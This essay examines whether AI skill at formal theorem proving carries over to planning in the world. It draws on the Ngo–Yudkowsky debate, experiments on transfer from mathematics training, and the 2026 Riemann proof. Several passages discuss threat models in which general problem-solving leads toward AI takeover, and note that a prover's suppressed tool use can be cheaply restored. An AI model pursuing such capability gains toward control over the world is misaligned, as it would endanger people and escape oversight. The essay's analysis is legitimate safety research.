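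The earlier checks can't rule out that skill at proof search carries over to planning in the world, because they cover only what a prover does during a proof. A company trying to build a better prover could therefore unintentionally build most of what a better planner needs.

An ability can also carry over without a goal. Someone who picks locks as a hobby has the skill to burgle a house but may not want to. This distinction helps make sense of the 2021 conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, because Ngo opened with a claim about goals and Yudkowsky answered with one about abilities.

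### Theorems, handaxes and red cars

Ngo expected that a prover could far surpass people without acquiring goals about the world. He reasoned that training builds in only the traits it rewards. An AI that answers questions and rarely deals with the physical world would lack many traits needed to achieve things there, because those traits would have helped it little in training.

Yudkowsky replied that this estimate had a predictable bias. Human reasoning evolved for making stone handaxes and dealing with other people, and mathematicians now reuse parts of it to prove theorems. People who don't know which parts are reused will think of mathematics as a separate skill. If they knew, Yudkowsky argued, they would find it more plausible that an AI could go the other way, from proving theorems to making handaxes and manipulating people.

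He had made a similar point in an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training in many domains. He noted that people design cars even though the human brain has a region for vision but none for designing cars.

Yudkowsky also compared the problem to building a system that drives red cars. A system that does this well will be very close to driving blue cars well, even if it has never encountered one. Engineers might train it to refuse blue cars, but they couldn't easily make it unable to drive them. The system may never drive a blue car, or need to, while driving red ones, but the danger is that something later uses the same ability to drive a blue car.

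The comparison with red and blue cars illustrates why good behaviour during proofs doesn't show that an ability is absent, but theorem proving and planning in the world may be less alike than the cars are. Paint has no effect on steering, whereas planning in the world involves hidden facts, irreversible mistakes and other people, so skill at proofs may carry over less easily than skill at driving a red car carries over to a blue one.

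Green's QA3 applied a theorem-proving search method to robot planning, but people had to write the description of the robot's room. If a modern prover's skill carried over in the same way, the prover would still need a world model from another source.

Yudkowsky later added that intellectual problems aren't special. He wrote that, by default, even making flint handaxes is connected to taking over the world if a system learns to make them in a very general way. On this view, what a system is trained on matters less than how general a method it finds. A prover that memorised a million tricks would worry him less than one that found a general way of getting from a starting point to a distant result.

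### How far the human example goes

Ngo answered that evolution differs from AI training in two relevant ways. Human ancestors had to survive all day in a hard environment, whereas a prover only has to solve problems. Genes also carry too little information to pass on what parents have learned, so each child has to learn about the world from scratch. Ngo thought this bottleneck had made humans more agentic. Yudkowsky agreed with both points and later called the bottleneck a valid reason why humans generalise. Engineers don't impose a similar limit on neural networks, which can store a vast number of particular patterns.

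The argument from human mathematicians has another problem. Humans did not evolve to prove theorems, so those who can must be reusing abilities that evolved for something else. They would do this whether or not theorem proving needs general abilities. The human case therefore shows that a general reasoner can learn mathematics, but it is weaker evidence that a system trained only on mathematics will become a general reasoner.

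They also disagreed about GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Ngo took it as some evidence for his side because it could do a number of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Yudkowsky thought it relied on masses of memorized shallow patterns and was therefore a poor guide to systems that solve problems more deeply. This evidence is now out of date. The Claude agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem could both reason and pursue a project for eleven days, although they didn't learn this from proofs alone.

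### What Yudkowsky conceded

Yudkowsky conceded much of what Ngo wanted. He imagined aliens offering to save the world in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem about whole numbers and their prime factors. He said a plausible way to get the proof was to build a shallow system that learned a huge number of proof patterns by practising on its own. An enormous memory and a deep search might make up for its lack of understanding. He wasn't sure this would work, but his view of intelligence didn't rule it out.

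He allowed that a superhuman formal prover need not be agentic, and he also made a concession about transfer. He expected AI built with near-future methods to generalise to taking over the world once it became sufficiently superhuman at almost anything. But he thought this would plausibly take a higher level of skill in theorem proving than in other tasks, especially if the network only recognised patterns and a separate program did the searching.

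So even someone who expects catastrophe by default wouldn't conclude from superhuman proofs alone that a system is close to dangerous planning. AlphaProof fits the design he described quite well, with a network that suggests tactics and a separate tree search. His concession is less reassuring about the agents of 2026, which fit that design badly because one language model recognises the patterns, chooses the direction and operates the tools.

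He also made a concession about speed. He said that an AI with the general intelligence of a "village idiot", trained only on domains like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. He gave no figure for how good a prover would have to be before it became dangerous.

Ngo wanted to base his case on a system that understands mathematics more deeply than people do, rather than on a shallow prover, and it is less clear that the concession extends to such a system. Yudkowsky suggested that people use the same reasoning in mathematics as when they infer the causes of what they see and hear, and that this reasoning might be impossible to separate from mathematics. If so, a system that learned mathematics deeply enough might also gain some ability in science.

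### Lumping abilities together

Ngo made the charge of bias in the other direction, saying that we will tend to lump human abilities together as one thing as long as we don't know how they work. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example that someone who didn't know about eyes and ears would be much more likely to assume that any sentient being must both see and hear.

Each of them had now accepted that the other's bias exists. People can wrongly treat abilities that share a mechanism as separate, or assume that abilities belong together because they occur together in humans. Only evidence about the mechanisms could show which bias is larger in the case of theorem proving.

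Ngo suggested that an AI might have some abilities without others. Running a company, he said, takes long-term memory, motivation, thinking about one's own thinking and the ability to stay coherent for a long time, while mathematics seemed to him much more a matter of recognising patterns. He imagined an AI trained on scientific experiments that last hours or days. It might be excellent at those but forget what it was doing after a week or a month, because nobody had trained it to remember for that long.

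Yudkowsky answered with Transformer-XL, a language model. He recalled that its developers had trained it on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and found that it could handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by one such tenfold jump, but Yudkowsky wouldn't have been surprised by two. In Ngo's example, this difference determines whether an AI trained on ten-hour tasks could stay on track for a month. One tenfold jump would take it to 100 hours, or about four days, and two would take it to 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

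They came closer to agreeing on how to recognise shallow learning, which is to test whether a system fails on a problem slightly outside its training data. Yudkowsky's example was a model that can multiply 27 by 18 but can't find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18 metres. He wanted to say that such a gap wouldn't surprise him, but admitted that, judging by Codex, OpenAI's programming model, the two problems are close together.

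### Training on mathematics, testing on other things

The direct way to study transfer is to train a model on mathematics and test it on something else. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a general language model, on 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. One version learned by imitating a larger model's worked solutions. The other learned through reinforcement learning, writing its own solutions and receiving a reward whenever the final answer was correct.

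| Test | Before training | After imitation | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| graduate-level science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| questions about planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| conversation about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

There are good reasons to doubt that the striking planning result is evidence of transfer. The test, ACPBench, was multiple choice, and the original model's 10.7% is lower than random guessing would score even with nine options per question. The model was probably failing to answer in the expected format, so almost any training that fixed this would have raised its score.

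Another of their models makes this explanation more likely. It imitated solutions that the larger model had written without its usual long reasoning. Its average mathematics score rose only from 27.7% to 32.3%, the smallest gain of any model, yet it scored highest on the planning questions, at 69.3%. That would be surprising if better mathematics had caused better planning.

The gain on planning questions also raises the overall measure. Huan and colleagues calculate each test's gain as a fraction of the starting score, average the gains, and divide the average for other reasoning tasks by the average for mathematics. They report a ratio of about 80% for the model trained with rewards. That model gained 511% on the planning questions and 35%, 37% and 7% on the other three reasoning tests. Its average gain is about 148% with the planning questions and 26% without them.

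Even a reliable gain on this test would not establish whether skill at proof search carries over to planning in the world. The test's questions come from classical planning domains, where someone has listed every object and action in advance. A model could answer all of them correctly and still fail to adjust a plan when a removal van arrives late.

The gains in science and programming are easier to believe, and they suggest that some skill carries over to other problems with definite answers. The training method made a large difference. Huan and colleagues also compared 14 other models, most of them trained by other groups. On tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, all nine models trained by imitation got worse, while four of the five trained with rewards got better. Those models also differed in size and data, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

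Training with rewards also changed the model less than training it to imitate short solutions. On the instruction-following test, a standard measure of how far a model's word probabilities have moved from the original was 0.019 for the version trained with rewards and 0.283 for the version trained by imitation. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore be retention, meaning that the model kept abilities that imitation would have damaged. Retention alone does not explain the rise in the programming score from 29.7% to 40.6%, but that rise could still come from better use of programming knowledge the model already had.

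### Training on formal proofs

Huan and colleagues trained on problems in ordinary language and checked only the final answers. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied Goedel-Prover-V2, a system trained on formal proofs. Its developers started with Qwen3-32B, a general model that was good at using tools and poor at Lean, and trained it on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. Qwen3-32B solved 14% of a set of competition mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, and Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 84%.

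Chung and colleagues tested whether models could correctly call tools such as weather services, databases and file systems, a skill that a system needs to act on a computer. The general model scored 89.4% and the prover 4.6%, so the system lost nearly all of this skill as it became much better at proving theorems.

They then tried to restore the skill using only Lean. They needed examples in which a model searches Lean's library and then writes a correct proof, but no available model could do both well, so the general model wrote the searches and the prover wrote the proofs. In one example, the task is to show that 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 never share a factor greater than 1. The model searches for a theorem and finds one that applies because 3 × (14n + 3) is one more than 2 × (21n + 4).

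After training on 100 such examples, the prover scored 83.8% on the general test, even though those examples included no weather services or databases and used a different format for calling tools. Using 1,000 or 18,000 examples didn't help further. Chung and colleagues conclude that training on proofs had suppressed the old ability without erasing it. This is convincing, since 100 examples of one search tool could hardly have taught a model to use so many others from nothing.

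Retraining restored the prover's ability to use tools but not its ability to recognize when to use none, which is an important part of planning. When none of the available tools was relevant, the general model correctly refrained from using them 80% of the time, but the retrained prover did so only 21.7% of the time. The prover had seen no examples in which the right choice was to use no tools.

Ngo could point to the collapse, because it shows that a model can get far better at proofs without gaining even simple tool use. Yudkowsky could point to the recovery, because it took very little training to turn a prover that couldn't use tools into one that could. But the recovered ability came from the general model. The experiment therefore supports his warning that a dangerous ability may be only a little training away, but not the idea that learning to prove theorems creates one. It also tests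 only single calls to a tool, which are far simpler than planning over weeks.

If a prover started out as a general model, its inability to use tools is not a reliable safeguard, because anyone with its weights and a few suitable examples could probably restore the ability.

### Why current provers can't settle the question

Nearly all the strong provers discussed so far contain a language model that had already been trained on text about computers, offices and people. If one of them plans well in the world, we can't tell whether it learned this from proofs or from the text. Huan's results have the same problem, because the model was trained on text about science and programming before it was trained on the 47,000 mathematics problems.

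*Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes an even clearer case. Its developers built the prover on Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming tool, partly so that they could switch to a better underlying model without any training. Here the skill carried over from general work to theorem proving, so if the prover were also good at organising a hospital move, that would be no evidence about whether learning to prove theorems improves planning.

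A cleaner experiment would start with three copies of an untrained network. Researchers would train one on formal proofs, with meaningless symbols in place of names like "ramp", train another on an equal amount of chess, and leave the third untrained. They would then train all three to move boxes in a simulated building with closed doors and slippery floors, and count how many practice runs each needed to become reliable.

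Suppose the untrained network needed 100,000 runs, the chess network 60,000 and the proof network 20,000. The proof network would then have learned something useful for the task that the chess network hadn't. If the proof network also needed 60,000, the benefit might come from any kind of long, structured practice.

A network trained this way might be a weak prover, and Yudkowsky expected transfer from theorem proving to appear only at high levels of skill, so a negative result would provide little evidence about transfer at those levels. Researchers could partly address this by testing the network at several stages of training to see whether its advantage grows as it gets better at proofs.

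A cheaper experiment would be to train one copy of a general language model on proofs and another on an equal amount of unrelated text, then test both on long tasks with tools. This would show what training on proofs adds to the kind of model companies use, but not what a system would learn from proofs alone. The first question may be more urgent.

### The Riemann proof as evidence

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 renewed the argument. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%. The uranium isn't weapons-grade, so it isn't immediately deadly, but the process that made it might soon produce something deadly. He also answered a common doubt about earlier results, that AI might be solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. People had named this problem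 in advance, and a week before the announcement forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

His claim that the methods behind the proof should work for "anything you can definitely test" is different from the one about handaxes. A teaching method may work for both the piano and the violin, although learning the piano doesn't teach anyone the violin. Similarly, a company could use one training method to produce an excellent prover and an excellent programmer, even if neither skill carried over to the other.

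The claim also depends on how much of planning people can test conclusively. A program can check a proof in minutes and a robot's route in a simulator, but a plan for moving a hospital gets one real trial, and people may disagree afterwards about how well it went. Yudkowsky's worry applies indirectly to this kind of planning, because he counts improving AI among the things that can be tested.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims made for AI, called the result amazing but doubted that it will generalise as widely as people hope. The proof needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. It also relied on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, which is presumably of little use in biology, business or robotics. Above all, formal checking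 is straightforward in mathematics and hard almost everywhere else. Marcus compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, a great achievement that didn't generalise to much else.

His best point is about checking, and it is closer to Yudkowsky's view than it first appears. Both expect progress to be fastest where machines can check the results. They disagree about how much of the world's important work machines can check, and whether that includes AI research.

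His other points are weaker. This proof needed human guidance, but many of the results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. The comparison with Deep Blue is less apt because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude can write programs and run commands as well as prove theorems. That breadth isn't evidence that skill at proofs carries over, though, since Claude has learned from much besides proofs.

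The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes a position between the two. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published a week before the Riemann proof, Patel (2026) argued that mathematics previews what will happen to AI research. The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that AI systems were starting to automate proof but had shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel replied that they had nevertheless solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

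Patel also thinks this weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians care about a conjecture largely because working on it may lead to new theories, so working through a long list of conjectures has limited value to them. AI companies mainly want methods that make training more efficient or models more capable, and they can use a method that works even if nobody can explain why.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be his video editor. Williams gives the example of an AI that solves the hardest mathematics problems but struggles to plan a wedding. Such a gap is evidence against strong, automatic transfer. If skill at proofs brought skill at general planning with it, a model that beat every mathematician should at least be a competent editor. The gap doesn't rule out weaker transfer,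 because the same model might have been an even worse editor without its mathematical training.

Patel expects the gap to close in another way. AI that is good at testable problems would speed up AI research, which would produce systems with much broader abilities. He discusses Cindy Wu's objection that somebody first has to define a measure of progress that AI can't game, and that this is most of the work. Patel answers that some good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

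If Patel is right, theorem provers could matter a great deal for planning in the world even if skill at proofs never carries over to it. Some evidence supports the early part of this route. Patel reports that METR concluded in November that Anthropic was progressing on well-scoped tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI in research. But AI research relies heavily on programming, which companies also train their models to do, so the finding doesn't show how much of the acceleration, if any, came from learning to prove theorems.
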